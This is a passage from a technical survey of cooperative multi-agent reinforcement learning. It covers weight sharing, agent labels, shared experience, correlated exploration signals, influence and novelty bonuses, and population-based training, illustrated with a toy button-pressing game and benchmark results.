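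### What sharing changes during training

An update based on five agents' trajectories uses five times as much data as an update based on one. *Parameter Sharing Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient for Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) claims that this makes learning nearly $N$ times faster with $N$ agents. A speedup that large is close to the best case, because agents in the same episode don't provide independent evidence. In the two-agent button game, if agents press 5% of the time, averaging their two gradient estimates reduces the variance from 553 to 290, almost as much as a second attempt would. If they press half the time, the variance falls only from 131 to 81.

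Anything one agent learns is immediately available to the others. If a warehouse robot discovers by chance how to deliver a shelf, every robot can do the same the next time it observes something similar. Sharing weights helps most with skills an agent can practice alone, because an action taken together teaches every agent that takes part, even if their weights are separate.

Finally, an agent's partners change when it does. Agents with separate weights can change in opposite directions. For example, if one agent in the button game presses 10% of the time and the other 50%, the first learns to press more often, because its partner is above the 28.6% threshold, while the second learns to press less often. Agents that share a policy without labels can't diverge like this, because every update changes all of them in the same way. An update that makes pressing 20% more likely therefore makes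 a joint press by five agents about 2.5 times as likely.

### The threshold stays where it was

None of this helps a team that starts out mostly waiting. If all $n$ agents press with the same probability $p$, the gradient of the team's expected reward with respect to that shared probability is

$$J'(p) = n\left[15p^{\,n-1} - 6(1-p)^{n-1}\right]$$

The expression in brackets is $Q(\text{press}) - Q(\text{wait})$, the gradient for one agent whose partners press with probability $p$. The shared gradient is $n$ times as large but changes sign at the same threshold. When two agents press 5% of the time, the shared gradient is −9.90 instead of −4.95, so they learn sooner to wait. If the code averages the agents' gradients instead of summing them, the factor of $n$ disappears.

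Identical weights also do not make the agents press at the same time. The network gives each agent a 5% probability of pressing, and each agent makes its own random draw, so a joint press is as rare as it is for independent learners. If the agents shared the random draw as well as the weights, they would all press together in 5% of attempts and never press alone.

### When half the team must act differently

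In the button game, the best policy is the same for every agent. *Trust Region Policy Optimisation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, which introduced HAPPO, describes a game where the best policies differ between agents. An even number of agents each choose 0 or 1. The team earns 1 if all agents in the first half choose 0 and all in the second half choose 1, or vice versa. Otherwise it earns nothing. Agents with separate policies can earn 1 every time.

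Now suppose that the agents share a policy without labels and all observe the same thing. Each of them must then choose 0 with the same probability $\theta$. Both successful joint actions contain $n/2$ zeros and $n/2$ ones, so

$$J(\theta) = 2\,\theta^{n/2}(1-\theta)^{n/2} = 2\left[\theta(1-\theta)\right]^{n/2}$$

The product $\theta(1-\theta)$ is largest at $\theta = 1/2$, where it is 1/4. The best that the shared policy can do is therefore

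$$J^{*}_{\text{share}} = 2\left(\tfrac{1}{4}\right)^{n/2} = \frac{2}{2^n}$$

This limit applies to the policy itself, so more training or better exploration can't overcome it. But the loss is exponential only because the game specifies which agents must take which role. If any even split earned the reward, the best shared policy would still choose at random, but large teams would succeed far more often than they do with specified roles.

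| Agents | Fixed halves | Any even split |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 50% |
| 4 | 12.5% | 37.5% |
| 10 | 0.2% | 24.6% |
| 20 | 0.0002% | 17.6% |

Agents in realistic tasks also rarely observe exactly the same thing, so the formula is a worst case. For example, two robots at a doorway can use a single rule, such as "the closer robot goes first," unless they are equally far from it.

The same study tested weight sharing on simulated robots, with each agent controlling part of the body. Sharing weights lowered the final performance of HATRPO, a close relative of HAPPO, and lowered it more with six agents than with two. By contrast, the study notes that methods with shared weights already win every battle on most StarCraft maps, including maps with several types of unit.

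### Several equally good solutions

Fu, Yu and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Some Common Practices in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, analyzed the two-agent case, which they call the XOR game. The game has the same form as the doorway example for HAPPO. A shared policy without labels succeeds at most half the time. With separate policies, any small difference between them tends to grow. If the second robot goes 40% of the time, the first succeeds 60% of the time by going and 40% by waiting. The first therefore learns to go more often, and the second then does better by waiting. Fu and colleagues proved that policy gradients with separate policies can reach one of the two solutions.

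They also proved that value factorization satisfying the individual-global-max condition can't represent this game's rewards, whether or not the agents share weights. The robots can still choose correctly if one's function favors going and the other's favors waiting, even though the team's value function undervalues the solution with the roles reversed.

A game called Bridge tested these ideas. Two agents start at opposite ends of a narrow bridge and have to swap places, so one must step aside for the other. The best possible reward is −0.48, and both separate policies and a shared policy with labels reached it in all three runs. A shared policy without labels averaged −0.64. QMIX and QPLEX did worse, averaging −1.18 and −1.48, with large differences between runs.

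Separate policies settle on one solution, which may be a drawback if the agents later work with different partners. Fu and colleagues therefore also let agents choose actions in sequence, as in the Multi-Agent Transformer. In a game where four agents earn a reward only by choosing four different actions, this method found all 24 solutions, while separate policies found only one. A shared policy without labels would succeed at most 9.4% of the time. However, choosing in sequence requires communication, and it slowed learning, particularly in games with many agents.

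### What a label can fix

The usual label is a list of zeros with a single 1 in the agent's position. Feeding it into the network gives each agent its own learned offset in the first layer, while all agents share the remaining weights. This is enough to solve the game with fixed halves, because the network can learn to output 0 for some labels and 1 for others. A label with only two values, one for each half of the team, would also be enough.

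Labels raise the highest reward a shared policy can earn, but they don't make that reward easier to find. Ten labeled agents that start by choosing at random succeed in one attempt out of 512, and twenty succeed in one out of 524,288.

Fu and colleagues measured how much labels help on StarCraft. The table shows median win rates in percent over six runs, all with versions of MAPPO.

| Map | Agents | Shared, no label | Shared, with label | Separate weights |
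|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2s3z | 5 | 99 | 100 | 99 |
| 5m_vs_6m | 5 | 35 | 89 | 44 |
| corridor | 6 | 93 | 100 | 82 |
| 6h_vs_8z | 6 | 80 | 88 | 11 |
| 10m_vs_11m | 10 | 87 | 97 | 78 |
| MMM2 | 10 | 92 | 91 | 13 |

The label made the biggest difference on 5m_vs_6m, where five identical marines face six. Separate weights can represent everything that a labeled network can, yet they did much worse on several maps, so pooled data must have helped a great deal. Fu and colleagues say that separate weights mainly hurt large teams, but the result on 6h_vs_8z, with only six agents, doesn't fit this claim well. In simulated football, separate weights matched or beat the labeled network in most scenarios. Fu and colleagues advise always including information specific to each agent, and considering separate weights if the team is small.

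Labels are now common even in research on independent learning. The agents in *Emergent Coordination and Phase Structure in Independent Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) share one Q-network and one replay buffer, and each has a label so that they can still develop different roles.

### Sharing with similar agents only

A developer can also divide the team into groups and give each group its own weights. *Scaling Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Selective Parameter Sharing* (2021) presents a method that forms the groups before reinforcement learning begins. The method learns a rough model of how each agent's actions affect its observations and rewards, then groups agents whose actions have similar effects. A team of flying and driving robots might end up with two policies, each trained on the experience of one type of robot.

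This keeps agents with different abilities from interfering with each other. It doesn't help with the doorway, where both robots have the same abilities and rewards. They would share a policy, but the solution requires them to act differently.

*Heterogeneity in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) instead repeatedly measures the differences between agents during training and regroups the agents. Training can begin with one shared network or with separate ones. The choice matters if the measure relies on behavior, because agents that share an unlabeled policy behave the same way until something else separates them.

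Other methods keep a single network but let agents use it differently. *Adaptive parameter sharing for multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Li, Lou and colleagues, 2023) assigns each type of agent its own region of the network, without adding trainable weights. *Prism* (2026) factors each weight matrix as $W = U\Sigma V^{\top}$, where $\Sigma$ is a diagonal matrix that sets the strength of each component. All agents share $U$ and $V$, but each learns its own mask over the strengths. In a layer with 64 inputs and 64 outputs, a mask adds 64 numbers per agent, compared with 4,096 for a separate matrix.

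### Shared experience with separate weights

Agents can also keep separate weights and still learn from one another's data. Christianos, Schäfer and Albrecht (2020), in *Shared Experience Actor-Critic for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, update agent $i$'s policy along

$$\delta_i \nabla \log \pi_i(a_i \mid h_i) + \lambda \sum_{k \neq i} \frac{\pi_i(a_k \mid h_k)}{\pi_k(a_k \mid h_k)}\, \delta_k \nabla \log \pi_i(a_k \mid h_k)$$

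The first term is the ordinary update from the agent's own step. The sum adds the other agents' steps, and agent $i$'s critic computes each surprise $\delta_k$. The fraction corrects for the difference between the policies. If agent $k$ took an action with probability 50% and agent $i$ would have taken it with probability 10%, the step's weight is multiplied by 0.2. $\lambda$ controls the overall weight of other agents' experience, and the experiments used $\lambda = 1$.

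In the hardest of four warehouse tasks, agents trained with this method, SEAC, received about 70% more reward than independent learners and 160% more than agents with one shared network. In a hunting task that gave no reward unless at least two of three predators reached the prey together, SEAC agents learned reliably over five runs, while independent learners and agents with a shared network failed. MADDPG matched SEAC there but learned nothing in most of the other tasks. When StarCraft agents received a reward only at the end of a battle, those trained with SEAC learned to run away from the enemy instead of winning.

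In the button game, shared experience pushes the agents' pressing probabilities in the same direction. For the two agents that press 10% and 50% of the time, the gradients toward pressing are +4.5 and −3.9 when each learns only from its own experience. With $\lambda = 1$, each agent's update adds the two gradients, so both agents have a gradient of +0.6. If the two start with the same probability of pressing, sharing doubles their gradients but doesn't change the threshold.

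The doorway example shows a possible drawback of sharing experience. Suppose one robot goes 60% of the time and the other 50%. With $\lambda = 1$, both follow the same average gradient, so they stop near 55% and 45% and succeed only about half the time. The gap between them grows only if $\lambda$ is below 1, so that each robot gives more weight to its own experience than to the other's. Christianos and colleagues found that SEAC was largely insensitive to $\lambda$ in their tasks, perhaps because their agents observed different things and had less need to break a tie.

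### Rewarding agents for being different

A diversity term gives agents extra reward for behaving differently. CDS, a 2021 method based on value factorization, rewards behavior that reveals which agent produced it. Fu and colleagues compared it with MAPPO in six football scenarios. In a simple passing scenario, CDS won 84% to 87% of the time, compared with 43% for labeled MAPPO and 53% for MAPPO with separate weights. In each of the other five, the better version of MAPPO did better than CDS. Because CDS and MAPPO use different underlying algorithms, these results don't isolate the effect of the diversity term.

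In the button game, the effect seems to depend on the size of the team. Let the bonus be $c$ times the information, in bits, that an agent's action gives about its identity. For two agents, the bonus is $c$ if one always presses and the other always waits, and zero if they act alike. If both are waiting and $c$ is between 6 and 15, either agent gains by pressing, and its partner then gains by pressing too. So the bonus leads both agents to press, even though it rewards them for acting differently.

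With five agents, a bonus big enough to make one agent start pressing leaves the team stuck. The information is greatest when two or three agents press. If a fourth agent started pressing, the bonus would shrink but the penalty would remain, so the team keeps losing 5.

### Benchmarks with and without sharing

*Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks* (Papoudakis, Schäfer and colleagues, 2020) reports the broadest comparison. The researchers ran nine algorithms on 25 tasks, both with and without shared weights. The algorithms included independent learners, methods with centralized critics, VDN and QMIX. Agents that shared weights received labels identifying each agent. The researchers tuned each algorithm on one task per environment, then trained it five times on every task. They gave policy gradient methods ten times as many steps as methods that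 reuse old data.

Sharing weights raised average returns in every environment except the climbing and penalty games. The difference was not clearly statistically significant when averaged over all algorithms and tasks, but some combinations gained more, especially where rewards were sparse. This fits the button game. A robot that rarely completes a delivery benefits from its teammates' deliveries, but the climbing and penalty games are hard because the best action looks bad on average, and pooling data doesn't change that average.

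The warehouse results seem to conflict with those for SEAC, where one shared network did worse than independent learning on the hardest task. One possible reason is that the shared network in the earlier comparison apparently had no labels. The two studies also tuned their algorithms differently.

Recent theory supports the view that sharing mainly saves data. *When Do Multi-Agent Systems Outperform?* (2026) compares how efficiently teams and single agents learn. Shared weights reduce the range of policies the learner must search, which improves the constants in the analysis but doesn't change its main conclusion. Teams still have an advantage when a task divides into independent parts, but lose efficiency when the parts depend on one another.

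Labels may become less effective as the number of different behaviors grows. *Single or Multiple Policies for Phase-Structured Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) studied tasks that require different behavior in successive phases. A single policy that received a clock as input performed worse as the number of phases increased, while separate policies for each phase did not. Adding weights to the shared policy didn't help and sometimes hurt, so the problem lay in training rather than capacity. Conflicting gradients were not the main cause either. The study tested phases of a task rather than members of a team, but the clock served the same purpose as a label.

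## How can agents be made to explore together?

Agents that share a policy in the button game still press at different moments, because each makes its own random draw. Suppose instead that one random signal, visible to all of them, tells them to press with probability $q$ and to wait otherwise. If they all obey, nobody presses alone, and the team's expected reward is

$$J(q) = 10q + (1-q) = 1 + 9q$$

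This rises with $q$ everywhere, so there is no threshold below which learning lowers $q$. With $q = 0.05$, five agents press together once in 20 attempts, compared with once in 3.2 million if each agent presses independently 5% of the time. The team's average reward while exploring is also much higher, at 1.45 instead of −0.36.

The calculation assumes that all the agents interpret the signal the same way. Suppose the signal has 16 possible values, and each untrained agent has a 5% chance of pressing in response to any given value. For five agents with separate weights, the chance that at least one value makes all of them press is about 1 in 200,000. Agents that share weights and observe the same thing respond identically, which raises that chance to 56%. A common signal is therefore much more useful if the agents also share weights or have some other common way of interpreting it.

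### What the agents lose without the signal

If training has raised $q$ to 1, every agent always presses and the signal no longer matters. Removing the signal earlier lowers the team's average reward. With $q = 0.5$, a team of five agents averages 5.5 with the signal, but −4.34 without it if each agent presses half the time independently of the others.

A developer can also use the signal only to collect data. In the recorded attempts, pressing always earned 10 and waiting always earned 1, so even independent Q-learners that never see the signal would learn to press. They would still learn to press if each agent did the opposite of the signal 5% of the time. With $q = 0.05$, pressing would then earn 1.1 on average and waiting would earn −0.1.

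In theory, a cooperative team can always do without the signal in the end. *Policy Iteration for Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (2014) studies a correlation device, which is a small machine whose state every agent sees at each step. That state carries no information about what the other agents have observed. For any team that uses such a device, some team without one does at least as well from the same starting state, though its agents may need more memory.

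Shared randomness matters more when agents have to imitate several good strategies. In *Multi-Agent Coordination via Support-Preserving Distillation*, Lee, Na and colleagues (2026) train agents from a fixed set of recordings. A central network learns to generate joint actions, and the separate agents then learn to imitate it. In the doorway example, if each robot goes first in half of the recordings, robots that imitate these frequencies independently succeed only half the time. With continuous actions, imitation can also average the alternatives, so two robots that should both swerve left or both swerve right may learn to drive straight ahead.

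Lee and colleagues therefore also study a version in which the agents share part of their random input when they act. The agents select the same alternative, but each still chooses its actions from its own observations. They don't need a communication channel, because they can generate the same random numbers from a seed they received in advance. *Provably Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Decentralized General-Sum Markov Games* (2021) compares such a seed to the trusted coordinator in a correlated equilibrium, where each agent follows the coordinator's recommendation because it can't gain by deviating.

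*Signal Instructed Coordination in Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019) claims that a shared random signal can in theory coordinate separate agents as a central controller would. But the signal contains no information about what an agent's partners have seen, so the claim can hold only where the agents don't need that information.

### MAVEN gives the team one signal per episode

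*MAVEN* (Mahajan, Rashid and colleagues, 2019) applies this idea to QMIX by conditioning every agent's Q-values on one random value $z$ per episode. A small network takes the initial state as input and draws $z$. Q-learning trains the agents' responses to each $z$, and the total reward of the episode trains the network that draws it.

All values of $z$ could still lead to the same behavior. To prevent this, another network tries to guess $z$ from the team's trajectory $\tau$, and training increases

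$$\mathcal{H}(z) + \mathbb{E}\left[\log q(z \mid \tau)\right]$$

where $\mathcal{H}(z)$ measures how varied the draws are and $q(z \mid \tau)$ is the probability that the guessing network gives to the true $z$. The second term is large only if different values of $z$ produce recognizably different behavior. After training, the agents still need a common $z$ for each episode.

In long tasks, it matters that the agents' shared random signal stays fixed for the whole episode. Suppose a task requires ten joint presses in a row, and each draw of the signal has a 5% chance of telling the agents to press. A single draw for the whole episode produces all ten presses once in 20 episodes, while a new draw at every step produces them about once in $10^{13}$. *A Variational Approach to Mutual Information-Based Coordination for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses a common random variable at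 each step, which adds correlated noise to the agents' movements.

Mahajan and colleagues argue that QMIX needs this kind of exploration because more random exploration may not help it. In their example, two agents each choose A, B or C. They receive a reward of 10.4 if both choose A, 0 if one chooses A and the other B, and 10 otherwise. After trying all combinations equally often, QMIX estimated the reward at 6.08 for both choosing A and 11.87 for both choosing C, so it selected C for both. The loss here is only 0.4, but for two agents with three actions, their proof covers cases in which the best joint action's reward is up to 50% higher than that of the alternatives.

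The MAVEN paper concludes that increasing QMIX's exploration lowers its chance of learning the best action, but it proves only that a lower bound on the chance of failure rises with exploration. The conclusion also depends on the game, since uniform exploration leads QMIX to press in the button game. MAVEN's advantage is that it has a separate monotonic approximation for each value of the latent variable $z$, and one of these may rank the best joint action first even if a single approximation would not.

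Mahajan and colleagues tested MAVEN on a sequence of ten payoff tables, in which two agents must repeatedly choose the right joint action and then switch to another at the end. A reward of zero ends the episode. The task requires simultaneous action because the reward depends on what both agents choose at the same step. Over 20 runs, the median QMIX team stayed at a total reward of 10, while MAVEN reached the optimum of 13.

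On StarCraft, MAVEN did much better than QMIX on the corridor and 6h_vs_8z maps, but about the same on easier ones. These results are weaker evidence for a shared signal, because independent PPO later won almost every battle on corridor without one. A more specific test used a map where two marines could reach an enemy by a short or a long route. When the short route was closed halfway through training, MAVEN soon switched to the long one, while QMIX did not recover.

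### Messages and causal influence

A message can also be a common signal, even if it contains no information about the environment. If one agent sends "press" at random in 5% of attempts and the others obey, the team explores exactly as it would with an outside signal. But the agents first have to learn this convention, and the sender gains nothing until the listeners respond, while the listeners have no reason to respond until the message predicts something useful.

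Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, addressed this problem with a bonus for affecting other agents' actions. After agent $k$ acts, the algorithm works out how each other agent $j$ would have behaved if $k$ had acted differently. It then compares $j$'s actual action probabilities with the average over these alternatives:

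$$c_k = \sum_{j \neq k} D_{KL}\left[\,p(a_j \mid a_k, s_j)\,\big\|\,p(a_j \mid s_j)\right]$$

The divergence $D_{KL}$ is zero if $k$'s action made no difference to $j$, and grows as the two sets of probabilities differ more. Suppose a partner in the button game sees an agent's choice before making its own and always copies it. If the agent presses 5% of the time, its bonus is 3.0 for pressing and 0.05 for waiting, which encourages joint presses.

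However, the bonus rewards harmful influence as much as helpful influence. If the partner always did the opposite of the agent, the agent would receive the same bonuses and the team would always lose 5. The bonus also disappears if the agent becomes fully predictable, so with a weight of 3 on the bonus, an agent whose partner copies it would settle at pressing 95% of the time instead of 100%.

Jaques and colleagues tested the bonus in two games where each agent received its own reward. In Cleanup, agents clean a river so that apples grow, and in Harvest they must avoid picking too many apples. Neither game requires simultaneous action. One baseline was A3C, a standard policy gradient method with a critic. In the other, agents could see one another's actions but received no bonus. Over five runs per setting, agents with the bonus earned significantly more in total than either baseline. They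 also exceeded the previous best totals of 275 in Cleanup and 750 in Harvest.

In one Cleanup team, the agent trained for influence moved only when it was pursuing an apple, so its teammates could tell from its movements whether apples had appeared outside their view. Jaques and colleagues then gave agents an explicit communication channel and rewarded them for messages that changed a listener's next action. The listener learned its own actions from ordinary rewards alone, so it could ignore useless messages. In Cleanup, the messages worked best when the influence bonus was the sender's only reward for them.

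The more messages influenced an agent, the more it tended to earn, with correlations of 0.67 in Cleanup and 0.34 in Harvest. This fits the idea that the messages carried useful information but doesn't prove it, since more capable agents might both listen better and earn more. The agents also met repeatedly, so a sender that gave unreliable information would have lost its influence, a reason to be reliable that it wouldn't have in a single encounter. An unplanned channel, such as files that agents in separate training attempts can all read and write, could in principle supply the same kind of correlation.

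### Influence on what a teammate experiences

Agents can also affect one another through the environment. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Influence-Based Multi-Agent Exploration*, introduced two bonuses for this, EITI and EDTI. In EITI, agent 1's bonus is proportional to

$$\log \frac{p(s_2' \mid s_1, s_2, a_1, a_2)}{p(s_2' \mid s_2, a_2)}$$

where $s_2'$ is its teammate's next state. The top line takes agent 1's position and action into account, and the bottom line leaves them out. Suppose agent 2 can walk through a door only while agent 1 stands on a switch, which it does 5% of the time. When agent 2 gets through, the ratio is $1/0.05$ and the logarithm is 3.0. If agent 1 makes no difference, the bonus is zero. EDTI also considers how valuable the teammate's new situation is. Both methods give each agent a separate curiosity bonus for unfamiliar states.

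In the Pass task, two agents earn a reward only when both have moved to another room. One has to stand on a switch while the other goes through the door and then lets the first one in. They need to be in the right places at the same time, but neither has to act at an exact moment, since an agent can wait on the switch. Several methods solved the task, including a central controller with curiosity about the whole state, but EITI and EDTI learned much faster.

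Push-Box requires simultaneous action because a heavy box moves one cell only if two agents push it in the same direction at the same step. The team earns 1,000 when the box reaches a wall. In five runs per method, the baselines struggled to earn any reward, while EITI and EDTI were considerably more successful. The baselines included ordinary PPO, individual and global curiosity, and Jaques and colleagues' influence bonus. EITI and EDTI have an advantage because they give a bonus whenever the box moves, long before it reaches the wall.

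The button game has no such intermediate step. Even if a joint press turned on a light both agents could see, they would get the influence bonus only after a joint press, which already earns 10. The bonus would strengthen learning from the first success without making that success any more likely.

Rewarding agents for influencing each other can also distract them. In a maze with three doors, only one of which led to a reward, agents trained with EITI still treated all three alike after 7,400 updates. Agents trained with EDTI singled out the useful door, because EDTI accounts for the value of an interaction.

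### Choosing a shared goal

*Cooperative Exploration for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Jain and colleagues, 2021) introduced CMAE, in which all agents try to reach the same rarely visited state. The algorithm counts how often each value of a state variable has occurred. It starts with single variables, such as the position of a box, and gradually adds combinations. To choose a goal, it finds variables whose values it has explored unevenly, samples some past states, and picks the state with the rarest value of those variables. Separate exploration policies learn to reach this goal, while the ordinary policies learn to earn the team's reward. The agents act with a mixture of the two, and the share of exploration falls to zero over time.

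Liu and colleagues compared how many attempts agents need to try all $m$ joint actions in a game. Agents that choose at random need $m(1 + 1/2 + \dots + 1/m)$ attempts on average, while agents with shared goals need exactly $m$. Five agents with a button each have 32 joint actions, so the numbers are about 130 and 32. Agents that usually wait need 3.2 million attempts to press all five buttons at once, so most of the gain in this case comes from no longer exploring around a policy that rarely presses.

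*Influence-Based Reinforcement Learning for Intrinsically-Motivated Agents* (2021) proves that without coordination, the number of attempts grows at least exponentially with the number of agents. Shared goals prevent repeated attempts, but the number still grows exponentially. CMAE therefore relies on the fact that rewards often depend on only a few variables. Two agents and a box on a 15 by 15 grid have 11.4 million combinations of positions, but the box alone has only 225.

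CMAE solved Pass, Push-Box and the maze with three doors in every run within three million steps, while ordinary Q-learning, Q-learning with a novelty bonus, EITI and EDTI all scored zero. The zero scores for EITI and EDTI seem to conflict with Wang and colleagues' results. But Wang and colleagues reported progress in model updates rather than environment steps, so EITI and EDTI may need more data than Liu and colleagues allowed.

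The StarCraft results show how much CMAE's advantage depends on the reward. The table gives win rates, in percent, averaged over five runs. The dense reward is the benchmark's default, and the sparse one depends only on the outcome of the battle.

| Battle and reward | QMIX | QMIX with novelty bonus | CMAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3m, sparse | 0 | 12 | 48 |
| 2m_vs_1z, sparse | 0 | 20 | 44 |
| 3s_vs_5z, sparse | 0 | 0 | 0 |
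| 3m, dense | 98 | 97 | 99 |
| 2m_vs_1z, dense | 97 | 96 | 98 |
| 3s_vs_5z, dense | 75 | 78 | 81 |

These battles reward coordinated fire but don't require all units to act at the same instant. The 48% win rate on the first map also varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 35 points. When CMAE explored the full state instead of small sets of variables, its win rate on that map fell to 9%. On the last map, units win only by scattering the enemies and fighting them one at a time, and no method found this strategy without intermediate rewards.

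Amato notes concerns about CMAE's scalability and says it needs domain knowledge to choose the sets of variables. Liu and colleagues say their selection rule doesn't use any. However, the method starts from a list of meaningful variables, such as the box's coordinates, which a camera image wouldn't provide.

CMAE's goals can only come from states the agents have already reached. If five agents each press 5% of the time, exactly three of them will press in about one of every 900 attempts. If the state records which buttons they pressed, they can then practice this combination and discover larger ones from there. The −5 penalty wouldn't stop them, provided the exploration policies learn only to reach goals.

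### Rewarding new combinations

In the button game, a novelty bonus based on each agent's own experience soon stops helping. Once every agent has pressed a few times, pressing is no longer new to any of them, even if they have never all pressed together. A joint novelty bonus rewards each new combination of actions, including the first time all the agents press together.

Toquebiau, Benamar and colleagues (2024), in *Joint Intrinsic Motivation for Coordinated Exploration in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, proposed such a bonus, called JIM. It combines all the agents' observations into one input $\mathbf{o}$ and gives that input to two neural networks. One has fixed random weights, and the other learns to predict its output. The prediction error $N(\mathbf{o})$ is large for unfamiliar combinations and shrinks as they become common. The bonus is

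$$\max\left[N(\mathbf{o}_{t+1}) - \alpha N(\mathbf{o}_t),\; 0\right] \times b(\mathbf{o}_{t+1})$$

The first factor rewards moving from a familiar combination to a less familiar one. The second, $b$, is larger when the new combination differs from those seen earlier in the episode. All agents receive the same bonus on top of the team reward.

Toquebiau and colleagues compared QMIX alone, QMIX with individual novelty bonuses, and QMIX with JIM, which rewards joint novelty. In a box-pushing task where one agent could move the box alone, both bonuses worked about equally well and QMIX alone failed. JIM did better than individual novelty when two agents had to choose matching landmarks. The agents earned 10 per step if both stood on red, 2 if both stood on blue, and 0.5 if only one stood on blue. One agent could wait on red for the other. Agents trained with QMIX alone almost always chose blue.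 Agents learned the best strategy in only two of 11 runs with individual novelty, but in more than half with JIM.

In another task, four agents moved along a line, and the team earned a high reward only near one combination of positions. Agents trained with JIM found this combination in 8 of 11 runs. Agents trained with QMIX and no bonus found it in 2, and agents given individual novelty bonuses never found it, so individual bonuses can work less well than no bonus.

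Rewarding joint novelty does not always work best. *Coordinated Exploration via Intrinsic Rewards for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019) found that agents given a bonus for new combinations of positions searched the whole space, but learned less efficiently than agents trained with built-in preferences about how to spread out. *Episodic Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning with Curiosity-Driven Exploration* (2021) describes a small grid game in which global and individual curiosity can both fail. Individual curiosity brought the agents close to the goal but didn't reliably get them to coordinate there.

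Chitnis, Tulsiani and colleagues (2020), in *Intrinsic Motivation for Encouraging Synergistic Behavior*, rewarded a narrower kind of novelty, joint actions whose effects differed from the predicted combination of each agent's effects when acting alone. Two robots would earn much more for moving a box that neither can move alone than for pushing separate light boxes. In two-armed manipulation and locomotion tasks with sparse rewards, agents learned more efficiently with this bonus than with the task reward alone or an ordinary surprise bonus.

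### What the bonuses cost

The number of possible combinations grows quickly with the size of the team. In the task with agents on a line, each agent had 40 positions, so two agents had 1,600 combinations and four had 2.56 million. Twenty agents with a button each have over a million combinations, and only one of them earns 10. A joint novelty bonus rewards all of them at first. The bonus must also outweigh the penalties. In the button game, waiting earns 1 and a partial press loses 5, so a new partial press is worth trying only if its bonus exceeds 6.

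*Counterfactual Conditional Likelihood Rewards for Multiagent Exploration* (2026) estimates how much each agent's observation contributed to the novelty of the joint observation, and rewards the agent only for that contribution. This reduces duplicated search, and agents learned faster in continuous tasks with sparse rewards. By contrast, *Intrinsic-Motivation Multi-Robot Social Formation Navigation with Coordinated Exploration* (2025) keeps a broad bonus for robots that move in formation, combining the novelty of joint states with the randomness of the robots' joint policy.

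More variety isn't always useful, even for one agent. *Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents* (2026) warns against simply maximizing the variety of states that a language-model agent visits in a long task. In a simulated household, one agent kept going back and forth between a fridge and a microwave without completing its task. The paper proposes penalizing actions that bring no new information while keeping the task reward, so that exploration stays tied to finishing the task.

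A language model can also help choose where a team should explore. *Stop Wandering, Find the Keys* (2024) uses one to identify a task's key states, then gives the agents a bonus based on the few state variables that matter for reaching them. These key states resemble CMAE's shared goals, but the language model chooses them using information about the task instead of visit counts. It could therefore suggest a joint press before the agents have tried one.

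The method could give each agent its own bonus, but the implementation gives all agents the same one because separate bonuses would bring back the noise and nonstationarity of independent learning. The approach depends on the model correctly identifying which states matter, and a mistake would lead the whole team to explore the wrong states.

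## What does training in a population add?

Joint exploration changes what one team tries. A developer can also train many agents or teams in parallel and let the successful ones replace the rest. Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues (2017), in *Population Based Training of Neural Networks*, introduced the standard method, population-based training (PBT). They designed it to adjust settings such as the learning rate, which developers otherwise have to choose before training. Each member of the population has its own weights and settings and goes through a loop:

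1. Train. The member takes many ordinary gradient steps with its current settings.
2. Compare. The algorithm measures the member's score and compares it with the scores of other members.
3. Copy. If the member is doing badly, it takes over the weights and settings of a better one.
4. Perturb. The algorithm changes the copied settings a little, for example by 20% up or down, and the member returns to step 1.

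The members train in parallel, so the run takes no longer than training one of them. But a population of 30 needs about 30 times the computation.

The score in step 2 can be anything the developer can measure, even if it has no usable gradient. In a toy example, two members start with the numbers $x = y = 0.9$, and the score to maximize is $1.2 - x^2 - y^2$, a formula neither member has access to. One member follows a gradient that shrinks only $x$, and the other follows one that shrinks only $y$, so each reaches a score of only about 0.4 on its own. A member that copies the other's partial solution and then changes its settings can shrink both numbers and approach a score of 1.2.

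### Selection in the button game

Suppose a developer trains many five-agent teams whose initial probabilities of pressing are spread evenly from 0 to 1. About 56% of the teams start above the threshold of 0.443, learn to press and earn 10. The others learn to wait and earn 1. The algorithm then compares the teams' results and replaces the waiting teams' policies with copies of the pressing teams' policies. Gradient steps could never turn a waiting team into a pressing one, because they would have to pass through the bad policies in between.

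If all the teams start near 5%, they all learn to wait, so selection has no other behavior to copy. Perturbing their learning rates only changes how quickly they learn to wait.

The timing of the comparison also matters. If the initial probabilities of pressing range from 0 to 60%, about 26% of the teams are above the threshold. But at first, a team that presses half the time earns much less on average than one that rarely presses. Its agents must press more than 83% of the time before it earns more than a team that always waits. An early comparison would therefore replace the teams that were about to succeed. PBT lets members train for a minimum number of steps between comparisons, but a developer can't easily tell how many are enough.

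So far each member of the population has been a whole team. If the algorithm instead draws five individual agents at random for each attempt, an agent's partners press at the population's average rate. With initial probabilities of pressing spread from 0 to 80%, that rate is 40%, so every agent learns to wait. Under the same conditions, 45% of fixed teams would learn to press, and the rest could copy them.

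The settings can include the reward. Suppose each team trains with its own bonus for pressing, while the algorithm compares teams by their true reward. In a team whose agents press 5% of the time, a bonus above 4.9 makes pressing the better action. If the algorithm draws bonuses between 0.1 and 10 on a logarithmic scale, about 16% of teams get one that large. They learn to press, and the others copy them, even though every team started at 5%. However, someone has to identify pressing as an action that might deserve a bonus.

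### Capture the flag

*Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2018) used evolved rewards of this kind to train agents for the video game Quake III Arena. Two teams of two each try to carry the other team's flag to their own base. A capture counts only if the team's own flag is at home, and players can tag opponents to send them back to their own base. Games last five minutes, and the training maps vary widely. Each agent learns independently, sees only its own screen and has no channel for messages.

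The population had 30 agents. For each game, the algorithm picked agent $i$ at random and then drew three others, favoring those of similar skill:

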